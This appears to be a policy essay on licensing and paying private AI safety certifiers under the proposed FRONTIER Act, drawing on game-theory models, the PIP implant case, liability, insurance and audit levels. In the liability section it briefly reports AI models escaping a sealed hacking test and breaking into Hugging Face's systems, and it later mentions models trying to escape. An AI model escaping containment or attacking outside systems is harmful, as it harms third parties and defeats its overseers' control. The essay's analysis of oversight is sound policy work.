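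The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order repeat assessments, which show whether an examiner reaches the same conclusion twice. Repeating the assessment with the same examiner can expose careless work, but a flawed method will produce the same wrong answer each time, so a repeat by a different examiner using different methods is more useful.

The most useful of these substitutes are planted faults and unannounced back-checks by an examiner with different methods, because they test the certifier instead of its clients. They can show that a certifier is incompetent or careless by current standards. But the licence is supposed to guarantee that a catastrophe is prevented, and these tests cannot show that current standards are good enough for that.

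### Paying certifiers to stay alert

Bova, Di Stefano and Han ask how a government should reward private regulators if it can't tell in advance which ones are good. Their model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players try different strategies and tend to copy those that do well.

The players are 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies. A government sets the payments but is not a player. Each regulator chooses either high quality, which means spending money on tools and staff that can detect unsafe work, or low quality, which is cheaper but detects nothing. The companies see this choice before making their own. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when they face a high-quality regulator.

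Each company is racing a rival to bring a new AI capability to market. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster that would destroy its gains. If a regulator catches an unsafe company, that company has to slow down. In the main results, it slows to half the speed of a safe one. Regulators matter most in what Bova and colleagues call the "dilemma zone", where society would be better off if the companies were safe but competition pushes them to take the risk.

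The government can pay regulators in two ways. A bounty rewards a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. The table shows a regulator's profit per company under the model's main values: high quality costs 1 more than low quality, the government pays 1.2, and a high-quality regulator catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies.

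| How the companies behave | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The bottom row explains the main result. Under the bounty, a regulator that invests in quality deters its clients from behaving unsafely. It then has nobody to catch, so it earns nothing and loses what it invested. Regulators learn to stop investing, and the companies go back to being unsafe. Under the vigilant incentive, the same regulator keeps its payment because its clients are safe, while a low-quality regulator loses its payment because it misses unsafe clients.

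The payment must be large enough to cover the extra cost of quality. If g is the payment, c is the extra cost and p_l is the chance that a low-quality regulator catches an unsafe company, investing in quality pays when

g > c / (1 − p_l²)

With the values in the table, g has to be more than 1. If low-quality regulators caught half of the unsafe companies, g would have to be more than 1.33, because they would keep the money more often.

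Vigilant incentives still leave some regulators low-quality, because when companies are safe whatever happens, a low-quality regulator earns 1.20 and a high-quality one only 0.20 (top row). Regulators then become complacent, which lets unsafe behaviour return. Even so, vigilant incentives substantially reduce unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, whereas bounties have almost no effect.

Combining the two schemes does not help. In the 2024 version, paying 20 per cent of the money as bounties was enough to undo the benefit, though 10 per cent did little harm. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if it gives the best ratings to whoever catches the most offenders. A licensing agency would make the same mistake if it renewed licences according to the number of faults a certifier found, so it should look at the faults the certifier missed.

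The FRONTIER Act comes closer to a vigilant incentive, because an IVO that fails to report a problem can lose its licence and the income that comes with it.

### What the model takes for granted

Low-quality regulators lose their payment in the model because the government always finds out when they miss an unsafe company. For catastrophic risks this is the very thing in doubt. Suppose the government discovers only a fraction d of the misses. When companies are safe only under a good regulator, a bad regulator that catches nobody keeps its payment with probability 1 − d, and quality pays only if

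g > c / d

If the government discovers every miss, a payment just above the cost of quality is enough. If it discovers one in ten, the payment has to be ten times that cost, and if one in a hundred, a hundred times. A government that relied on catastrophes to reveal bad certifiers would have to pay enormous sums to keep good certifiers honest. Back-checks and planted faults achieve the same effect much more cheaply by raising d, the chance of discovering a miss.

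The model also assumes that companies can observe a private regulator's quality when the government can't. This is plausible, since a developer sees the examination firsthand. If so, an agency could learn how thorough a certifier was by interviewing the developer's safety staff in confidence.

Bova and colleagues compare the market with a government that regulates companies directly and is just as good at detecting unsafe work. The government reduces risk more and eliminates unsafe behaviour throughout the dilemma zone. Outside that zone it does worse, because it keeps punishing companies for taking risks that society would accept. Private regulators stop investing there because the payment no longer covers their costs, so the market does less damage when the government has misjudged the risk.

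This favours private regulators when a technology may turn out to be fairly harmless. The argument is weaker for catastrophic risks. Bova and colleagues find that overregulation stops being an important concern once the harm to outsiders is large enough, so the direct regulator's better record on risk should then count for more.

Developers in the model do not choose their regulators, so it cannot show whether vigilant incentives would outweigh the pressure on regulators to please their clients. It also leaves out regulatory capture and competition between regulators. With ten AI companies instead of 50, the benefit of vigilant incentives shrank, and fewer regulators invested in quality where it was needed.

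### The PIP breast implants

Europe's experience with medical devices shows how long a certifier can miss an easy-to-find fault. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received the implants by the time they were withdrawn in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). European law required an audit of PIP's quality system before the company could sell the implants, and PIP had appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland to do it. A private certifier in this role is called a notified body.

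TÜV Rheinland said that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process and that it never had to check the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). But anyone who compared the figures in PIP's accounts could have seen that something was wrong. A French appeal court later pointed to "the obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

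The courts took more than a decade to decide what the certifier should have done. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* describes how a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, while German courts rejected similar claims. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the Toulon decision in 2015.

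The German case, in which Elisabeth Schmitt sought €40,000 in compensation for PIP implants she had received in 2008, reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. Its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. Under the ruling, national law determines when a certifier must compensate patients.

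This gave certifiers a reason not to look for problems, because they had to act on warning signs but had no general duty to carry out the checks most likely to reveal them. In October 2018, France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, took a stricter view and overturned the 2015 decision. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that the court ruled vigilance was an obligation, and Jersey Evening Post reported that the measures required of a certifier could include surprise visits.

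On 11 February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) announced the first appeal court decision holding TÜV Rheinland liable. DW reported an award of €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. That May, a Paris appeal court also found the company negligent, according to Euronews' *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court* (2021). In February 2023, the Aix court awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

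Three months later, the Cour de cassation overturned all or part of appeal judgments from three courts, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*. One of its decisions, *Arrêt n° 299 FS-B* (2023), partly overturned the 2021 Aix judgment in a case with more than 8,500 opposing parties. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that in 2024 the same court still accepted that a certifier could be liable if it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect.

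A licensing agency could not wait that long to decide whether a certifier was competent. The courts also had advantages that an AI agency may lack, because the product had already failed and investigators could open an implant and identify the gel. If an AI model helped someone plan an attack, experts might disagree about how much it had contributed or whether a reasonable examiner would have found the weakness.

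The PIP case also shows why back-checks must test the product. An agency that reviewed only TÜV Rheinland's audit files might have found that the certifier had followed its procedures. Similarly, a certifier could miss a dangerous weakness in an AI model if it only confirms that the developer carried out its planned tests and doesn't attack the model itself.

### Stricter approval and the shortage that followed

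The scandal helped bring about tougher European rules. A 2017 regulation made notified bodies reapply for approval, and teams that included experts from the European Commission and other countries helped assess them. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products. These rules address the main weaknesses seen in the PIP case.

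The new approvals took time, and manufacturers needed new certificates for thousands of existing devices as well as for new ones. There were too few approved certifiers to do the work. The EU had planned for the old certificates to expire by May 2024, but in March 2023 it extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, provided manufacturers met certain conditions. It feared that hospitals would run out of safe devices that lacked new certificates.

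Strict licensing of certifiers can keep products that passed weaker checks on sale for longer. Suppose ten certifiers can each examine 100 products a year, and 1,000 products need examining. If the agency approves only the best four, they can examine 400, and the other 600 must leave the market or stay on it under their old certificates. Europe mostly chose the second option for medical devices, so devices that had passed under the weaker system stayed on sale for years longer.

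Frontier AI has far fewer products, but each examination takes scarce specialists, and a model may be obsolete before its turn comes in a long queue. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers need an IVO only after the Under Secretary has licensed one with room for a client, so a shortage works in the developers' favour. An agency that sets a very high standard could leave the largest developers with no licensed examiner. If it sets a low standard to get the scheme started, it may struggle to raise it later, once developers have planned around the certifiers it approved.

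Punishing certifiers severely for mistakes can also reduce their number. Bova and colleagues find that a large enough penalty can eliminate low-quality examination for all but the lowest risks. But they warn that if good auditors are also likely to face the penalty, nobody may enter the market. A temporary licence with close supervision is a better answer to a shortage of certifiers than a permanently lower standard. A new certifier could begin with one client, and the agency could recheck all its work before letting it take on more.

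### Taking away a licence that clients need

Even an agency that identifies a bad certifier may hesitate to close it down. The certifier's clients would need a new examiner at once, and the remaining certifiers might be fully booked or unfamiliar with the clients' systems. The agency would also have to admit that it had licensed a bad certifier and that the models the certifier examined might be unsafe.

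Certifiers can work this out in advance. In the earlier example of a lenient certifier, a 10 per cent chance of detection was just enough to make honesty pay, with an expected penalty of $4 million against a gain of $3.5 million. If the agency revokes a licence in only half of detected cases, the expected penalty falls to $2 million and leniency is profitable again. A penalty half as severe would deter certifiers equally well if the agency always imposed it.

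Bova and colleagues see a similar difficulty in barring developers from a market where they are well established. They point to Microsoft, which still operates in the markets where it faced legal action over anti-competitive behaviour.

The FDA withdrew the accreditation of one of its private reviewers in 2021. It could do so without leaving device makers stuck, because they can apply directly to the agency. Revocation would be more credible for AI as well if a public examiner could take over a failed certifier's clients for a few months. Without such an examiner, an AI regulator could bar a weak certifier from taking new clients, assign a second examiner to its existing ones and move them elsewhere over several months. This would protect the clients from a sudden gap in certification, but it would keep a certifier the regulator no longer trusted in business for longer.

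### The agency's own experts

Every method of judging certifiers requires the agency to understand the work. It has to decide whether an unusual test is valid, plant realistic faults and tell honest disagreement from leniency. The vigilant incentives in Bova and colleagues' model also depend on a government that knows the latest AI systems well and can monitor the companies itself. Bova and colleagues conclude that private regulators complement government regulation but cannot replace it.

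Overseeing a handful of certifiers instead of 1,000 companies would save a government agency a lot of work in a field like hiring software, where there may be many developers and each examination is fairly routine. In frontier AI, there might be five developers and five certifiers, so the agency would have just as many organisations to oversee.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a public agency needs 20 specialists to examine each developer, or 100 for five. If certifiers do the main work and the agency repeats one examination in five, 20 specialists could handle the workload. But the agency has to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and if a competent team in each field needs at least 12 people, it needs 36 however few checks it makes. Another 14 to review licence applications and build planted faults bring the total to 50, half as many as it would need without certifiers.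 The agency still needs people with the same rare skills, and now has to compete for them with the certifiers as well as the AI companies.

Agencies could share some of the work. Hadfield and Clark suggest that less wealthy countries could rely on other governments' oversight of the same certifiers. If agencies pooled their back-checks, each would have more evidence about a certifier than it could collect alone. But sharing the work fails if every government leaves the checking to others.

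The US bodies that would judge certifiers currently have limited capacity. Connecticut has put its consumer-protection department in charge of approving certifiers in the state's pilot, according to LawAI. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has far less money than its British counterpart.

For catastrophic risks, the agency's need for expert staff cancels much of the saving from delegation, so the main argument for private certifiers has to be that they can find better methods. That benefit also depends on the agency's staff, because a certifier that invents a better test than the agency's own gains nothing from it when its licence comes up for renewal if the staff cannot recognise that it is better.

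## Liability, immunity and insurance

A certificate is worth more to a developer if it affects the outcome of lawsuits. In the United States, someone harmed by an AI system can sue its developer for negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. But the victim must prove that the developer neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. AI safety has few such precautions, so developers already do not pay for some of the harm they cause. A safe harbour, legal protection for meeting a standard or holding a certificate, further reduces what they pay.

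Lawmakers also have to decide what a certifier owes the victims if it approves a dangerous model.

### Ball's exchange of certification for protection

Ball proposed in 2025 that developers should receive protection from lawsuits in return for accepting private oversight. The scheme would work as follows:

1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private bodies that have the necessary expertise and are independent of the industry.
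2. A developer that wants protection signs up with one of these bodies, which publishes safety and security standards, certifies the developer if it meets them and audits it once a year.
3. While it holds the certificate, the developer is immune from all tort claims (claims for wrongful injury or damage) over other people's misuse of its models.
4. The developer loses this immunity if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Its certifier can also withdraw the protection if the developer stops complying.
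5. The commission periodically audits the certifiers and renews their licences. It can revoke the licence of a negligent certifier, for example one that ignored a client's breaches.

Ball's safe harbour does not cover a developer's own use of its models, or claims under statutes such as civil rights and consumer protection laws. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running the models itself, so the safe harbour would not have applied. If a customer had used the same models to attack Hugging Face, OpenAI, if certified, would have been immune unless it had been grossly negligent or worse.

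Ball's main reason for limiting certified developers' liability is that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Negligence usually depends on whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and Ball doubts that this test can limit a developer's liability, because people can use intelligence for almost anything. He accepts that most providers of basic technologies are heavily regulated, and in his scheme certification is the regulation that justifies limiting liability.

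Ball also thinks courts are a poor place to develop safety standards. Judges and juries without technical expertise would set the first standards in whatever cases happened to reach them. Victims tend to sue the party with the most money, which may not be the one most at fault. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on Anthropic's models. If Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if it played only a small part in the harm.

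Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball reports that only about half of the money awarded reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But that programme pays victims from a fund, and Ball's outline includes no such fund. Someone harmed through misuse of a certified model could sue only the person who misused it, who might be unable to pay or impossible to find.

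### When the certifier has missed something

Immunity removes a developer's financial reason to take precautions that its certifier has overlooked. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and reduces the chance of a $500 million harm by one percentage point. It prevents $5 million of expected harm, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would adopt it. A developer with immunity saves nothing by adopting it, and will probably do so only if the certifier insists. This does no damage if the certifier knows about the precaution, but otherwise the developer has little reason to look for it. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), an essay published by AI Frontiers, the law professor Gabriel Weil similarly argues that a liability shield replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow one to do whatever earns the shield.

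Existing law provides only part of that incentive. If victims could win just 20 per cent of such cases, the precaution would cost the developer $2 million and save it only $1 million in expected damages, so the developer would skip it even without a safe harbour. Immunity therefore does the most harm where courts would have handled a risk well and the certifier has missed it.

Ball suggests weaker versions of the protection. Immunity could apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, the law could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise, or it could offer no protection. A threshold would preserve the threat of lawsuits for the harms where a certifier's mistake matters most. Ball expects some companies would decline to join if the protection were too weak.

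His main safeguard against lenient certifiers is that if a certifier loses its licence, all its clients lose their immunity, including those that did nothing wrong. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. But revoking a lax certifier's licence would expose careful companies to lawsuits, and the commission might hesitate if the certifier had several large clients. Also, if clients lost immunity only for later harms, a client whose model had already caused a disaster would keep its immunity for that disaster.

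### What the 2026 measures change in court

The first version of SB 813 was close to Ball's idea. The enacted version and Connecticut's law give developers much less protection from liability, and the FRONTIER Act protects the certifier instead.

| Measure | Who benefits | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, first version | Certified developer | A legal presumption that it took reasonable care |
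| SB 813, as enacted | Possibly the audited developer | The audit is relevant but does not settle the case |
| Connecticut's pilot | Certified developer | The certificate helps its defence but gives no complete shield |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed IVO | Immunity from nearly all claims over a catastrophe |

Fathom has proposed a "rebuttable presumption" that a certified developer met a heightened standard of care, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. A victim could still win by producing enough evidence of carelessness, and the strength of the presumption depends on how easy that is.

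According to the text on GovBuddy, the enacted SB 813 requires a court deciding whether an AI system caused harm to treat an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" if the audit followed a standard identified under the law. Read literally, the clause makes the fact that an audit took place relevant, whatever the auditor found. A victim's lawyers would presumably ask to see the findings. If the auditor had warned about the weakness that later caused the harm, the report could become the best evidence against the developer.

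This gives a cautious legal department a reason to advise against an audit, which is voluntary in California. SB 813 also prevents a court from holding a developer liable solely because it failed to meet one of the standards. The law therefore gives developers a modest incentive to hire a certifier, and careful companies will probably respond to it more than careless ones.

The FRONTIER Act gives developers no safe harbour. The US House text leaves generally applicable state laws in force, which should include ordinary negligence law. After a catastrophe, victims could sue the developer but could rarely sue the IVO that had judged the developer's safeguards adequate.

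### Whether certifiers should be immune

The immunity covers all claims for losses from a catastrophic risk in a model the IVO assessed, if the IVO was licensed at the time. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a public health law, which requires that the person acted for a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and despite an obvious and very high risk.

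Victims would have to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not demand the IVO's internal documents before it had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that had met its obligations and followed the Under Secretary's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

Under these rules, if a model's cyberattack destroyed $20 billion of property but injured nobody, the owners could not sue the IVO even if it had lied in its report. The bill forbids an IVO to lie, but the daily fines in that part of the bill apply only to developers. An IVO that lied could lose its licence, and general criminal laws on false statements might also apply. On a literal reading, an IVO could face an ordinary negligence claim over an incident that injured 40 people, but not over one that injured 60, because only the larger incident meets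 the bill's definition of a catastrophe.

Supporters of immunity can argue that nobody would do the work without it. Suppose an IVO earns $10 million a year from examining a model that has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $20 billion of damage that year. If courts made the IVO pay for all the damage, its expected bill would be $20 million, twice its fee. Even a careful examiner will miss some dangers, and a jury that has seen the disaster may think the warning signs were obvious. American vaccine makers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. Ball recounts that fear of lawsuits made insurance unaffordable or unavailable.

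Limited liability complicates this argument. The owners of a company with $30 million in assets can't normally lose more than that, however large the damages, so their expected loss in the example is only $30,000 a year. Some firms would still enter the market without immunity, but they would tend to be those with little to lose. Large, established testing companies would have more reason to stay out. That is a better argument for limiting certifiers' liability than the claim that there would be no certifiers.

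The argument against immunity is that it reduces the penalty for leniency. In the earlier example of a lenient certifier, leniency brought in $3.5 million and risked a loss of $40 million, so honesty was more profitable once the chance of detection exceeded 8.75 per cent. If $25 million of that loss would have been damages, immunity reduces the loss to $15 million, and the chance of detection has to exceed about 23 per cent for honesty to be more profitable.

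For the rarest disasters, immunity may weaken deterrence less than this suggests, because a certifier can expect to be out of business or under new management before one happens. Even where it does not affect deterrence, immunity deprives victims of a source of compensation and the public of a way to find out what the certifier knew.

The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs more protection than it needs to. Ball would strip a developer of protection if it were grossly negligent, while the bill would protect even a grossly negligent IVO. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability at, say, ten times its yearly fee, require it to carry insurance for that amount, and remove the cap for recklessness and deceit. A careful IVO could then calculate its maximum loss before accepting a client, and carelessness would put more than its licence at risk.

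### Putting the examiner's own money at stake

Weil proposes replacing the hired certifier with an insurer. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, so an insurer would have to judge how dangerous each developer was before covering it. The insurer would lose money on victims' claims if it underestimated the risk, and lose the customer to a rival if it overestimated it.

The insurer could employ the same specialists as a certifier or hire an outside testing firm. It would monitor the developer during the policy and could require repairs before renewing it. A major new training run or the public release of a model's weights would trigger a new assessment. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more, giving them a reason to be open.

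Weil bases the idea partly on Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American company whose mark appears on electrical goods. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, as developers would pay an IVO. Weil argues that this arrangement works for UL because toaster buyers are usually the people a toaster might hurt, so they want strict tests. But many of the people an AI system might harm are strangers to both the developer and its customers.

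Compulsory insurance and a safe harbour work against each other. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, a set of comments sent to that group, argues that insurance probably will not work without liability (Weil and Arnold, 2025). If a certificate protects a developer from paying damages, the developer's insurer has nothing to pay either, and so has no reason to care whether the certificate is accurate.

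### What insurers will cover

Insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. More than 60 insurers applied for such exclusions in 2026. One of them, W.R. Berkley, proposed excluding claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Another, AIG, obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it.

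One reason is that insurers know too little about the risks of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that an insurer called Mosaic described AI as too much of a "black box". The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk, and it failed three. Insurers could not put a reliable limit on the largest possible loss, and they knew much less than their customers about how those customers used AI. Past losses also vary too widely to be a good guide. An error by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

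AI losses are also hard to insure because many could come at once. An insurer can cover thousands of houses because they rarely all burn down in the same year. But if thousands of companies use the same AI model, one fault could harm them all on the same day, and the insurer would have to pay all their claims at once.

Insurers therefore offer AI developers little cover compared with the harm the developers could cause. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Specialist insurers usually limit cover to $25 million to $50 million per customer. If a law required $10 billion of cover, developers might find no insurer willing to sell it. Weil replies that if a company can't afford the premium for its practices, it should change them. That is reasonable if insurers charge a high price, but if nobody will sell the cover at any price, the law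 becomes a ban on developing the most capable models.

Large developers might get around a compulsory insurance law by insuring themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurance companies owned by the businesses they insure. A captive puts no outsider's money at risk, so the law would have to exclude captives or limit how much of the cover they could provide.

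### Do insurers reduce risk or only price it?

A few insurers already examine AI systems before covering them. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and Beazley makes customers answer questions about how they govern their AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, combines certification with insurance. Its co-founder wants underwriters to certify companies that meet set standards and to provide a backstop for their customers if something goes wrong, according to Upstarts Media. AIUC offers up to $50 million per customer, so it loses its own money if it misjudges the risk of ordinary failures, but it would lose no more on a $10 billion disaster than on a $50 million one.

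Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and it is discouraging. According to CSIS's summary of a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. They set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They may even have helped to finance criminals by reimbursing ransom payments.

Trout (2026) is more hopeful in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He works for AIUC, which stands to gain from a larger insurance market, although he did the research before joining. He reports that cyber insurers have improved recently. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of using a yearly questionnaire, and they agree on some basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login.

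Trout also points to older industries. American workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after the law had made employers responsible for injuries and insurers had sent engineers into factories. Machines and working practices also changed in other ways, so it is unclear how much the insurers contributed. His evidence on pricing is more direct. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000. This is encouraging because the insurers had little data, but they were studying a few kinds of reactor that changed slowly.

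Insurance can also make safety worse. A developer may take more risks if an insurer covers its losses, and the insurer may find it cheaper to win lawsuits than to prevent harm. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. As a result, the customer learned less about how to prevent the next attack. He recommends transparency rules and clearer liability, which would give insurers less to gain from hiding mistakes.

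Competition on price is most dangerous when disasters are rare. Suppose a policy has a 1 per cent chance each year of costing the insurer $1 billion. A fair premium would be $10 million a year. An insurer that charges $5 million will win the customer, and it has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim. If it does, it will have collected $50 million and will look better managed than its careful rivals. Such an insurer, if it has only $200 million to pay claims, may be ignoring the other $800 million of the loss because it could never pay it.

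Government solvency rules are supposed to stop insurers from promising more than they can pay. Weil argues that officials could enforce those rules without understanding AI. That seems too optimistic for large risks, because an official can't judge whether an insurer has enough capital without some idea of how likely a disaster is and how many customers it would affect. The insurance commissioner would then face the same kind of problem that the licensing agency has in judging certifiers, but would at least be supervising companies that lose money on their mistakes.

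### Losses too large for any insurer

The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and neither a private insurer nor the developer could cover an AI disaster of that size. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $50 million. Insurance for the first $10 billion would have a fair premium of $10 million, or 1 per cent of the expected harm.

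Weil accepts this limit and wants separate public oversight of the largest risks. He also argues that many precautions reduce both small and large risks. For example, the safeguards that failed in the Hugging Face attack would matter if a more capable model tried to escape. The argument is persuasive for security and containment but weaker for biological weapons, because an insurer can reduce ordinary claims over false statements or copyright without making a model less useful to a terrorist.

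Developers could also share liability for the largest losses, with every frontier developer paying part of the damage that the responsible company could not afford. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that this shared residual liability would encourage companies to monitor one another and perhaps to set up joint insurance, as many large American law firms have done. Trout favours a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. If five developers each had $50 billion, shared liability would raise the money available to victims from $50 billion to $250 billion, which is still less than 2 per cent of the estimated cost of the pandemic.

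Investors could provide some of the money through catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes. They would put cash into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but would lose their money if a defined disaster happened. Because the cash is set aside from the start, the scheme avoids the risk that an insurer can't pay. Defining the disaster in advance would be hard for a risk that nobody has seen.

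Courts could make developers pay before a disaster happens. Weil supports extra damages after a near miss, high enough to reflect the harm that might have followed. If one near miss in a hundred would have become a $100 billion catastrophe, an extra $1 billion for each near miss would make the developer pay for the risk in amounts it could afford. But a court would have to estimate that probability, and American courts limit how far such damages can exceed the actual harm.

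### Letting the insurer choose the certifier

Insurers and certifiers could work together. CSIS wants governments to license IVOs because insurers cannot see how their customers use AI, and an article in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification under the FRONTIER Act would allow an insurance market to develop. This arrangement would discourage leniency most if the insurer chose and paid the certifier and recovered the cost through the premium. A certifier that wanted more work would then have to satisfy a client that loses money when a report is too lenient.

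This would work for harms that insurers can afford to cover. Congress would also have to narrow the FRONTIER Act's immunity, which appears to stop both insurers and victims from suing over a careless assessment after a catastrophe. Weil would make insurers that act as verifiers disclose their risk assessments and pay for false ones. An IVO working for an insurer should have a similar duty, since the insurer would risk its capital on the IVO's report.

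## A market with few developers and few certifiers

Certifiers may have very few examinations to sell, whether developers or their insurers hire them. The FRONTIER Act would make an IVO compulsory only for its top tier of companies, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Probably about six companies qualify. If a few certifiers share them, each certifier will depend heavily on one or two clients, and the licensing agency will find each certifier hard to replace.

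### Counting the clients

The revenue test excludes almost no frontier developers. The bill counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates as well as its own, so Google and Meta meet the test with their advertising revenue alone. OpenAI and Anthropic each sell tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI a year, and SpaceX's revenue counts toward xAI's total because SpaceX owns xAI.

The spending test is harder for outsiders to apply. The US House of Representatives text covers money spent on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI. It does not mention the cost of running finished models for customers, so the sums that companies announce for data centres overstate the relevant figure. Even so, any company that has trained leading models for three years has probably spent $10 billion, so OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI probably meet the test. Microsoft and Amazon certainly have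 the money, but they count only if they have trained a large enough model of their own. A Chinese company that does business in the United States might also qualify.

A reasonable range is five to eight, and the examples below use six. The Under Secretary may only raise the thresholds, so regulation could shrink this market but not enlarge it.

### Who could examine them

Some of the most experienced examiners are unlikely to become IVOs. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, but it belongs to a foreign government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Department of Commerce, which would issue the licences. METR does not accept money from AI companies, so it could not sell an examination to a developer without abandoning the policy that makes it credible.

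Other candidates include Apollo Research, the security-testing firm Irregular, the research group Transluce, and UL Solutions, the product-testing company that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories. A large accounting firm could also apply and hire the specialists it lacks. The bill allows an IVO to subcontract parts of an assessment, as long as the IVO remains responsible for the whole and the subcontractor follows the same conflict-of-interest rules.

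Subcontracting makes it easier to enter the market, but it could also mean there is less competition than there appears to be. If three IVOs all send their biological testing to the same small group of experts, a developer will get much the same test whichever one it chooses.

The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report on the market every year. It would count the licensed IVOs, assess whether they could meet demand, look for barriers to new entrants and judge how independent they were from the AI industry. The first report would be due a year after enactment. Developers would probably not need an IVO until about six months after that, so the first report would describe the market before any developer was required to use one. The office could also recommend changes to the law.

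### What a full examination would involve

The amount of work for certifiers depends on how thorough an examination has to be. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much an outsider can rely on an audit's conclusions.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes and studies AI auditing. Its funders include Halcyon Futures, Coefficient Giving, Fathom and the insurance start-up AIUC, and it has also accepted donations from non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. The paper has more than 40 contributors, including Ball and Weil, who disagree about liability. Others work for METR, Apollo Research, AIUC and UL Solutions, and some of these organisations could gain business from a law requiring audits. The contributors do not necessarily endorse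 every claim in it.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What could still be wrong | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, with some internal information | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | The company's documents may not match its practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; deeper technical access, internal records and staff interviews | The company ran its tests as it described and followed its own release rules | It may have hidden a model or a training run | $1 million or more |
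| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | The company may have tampered with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
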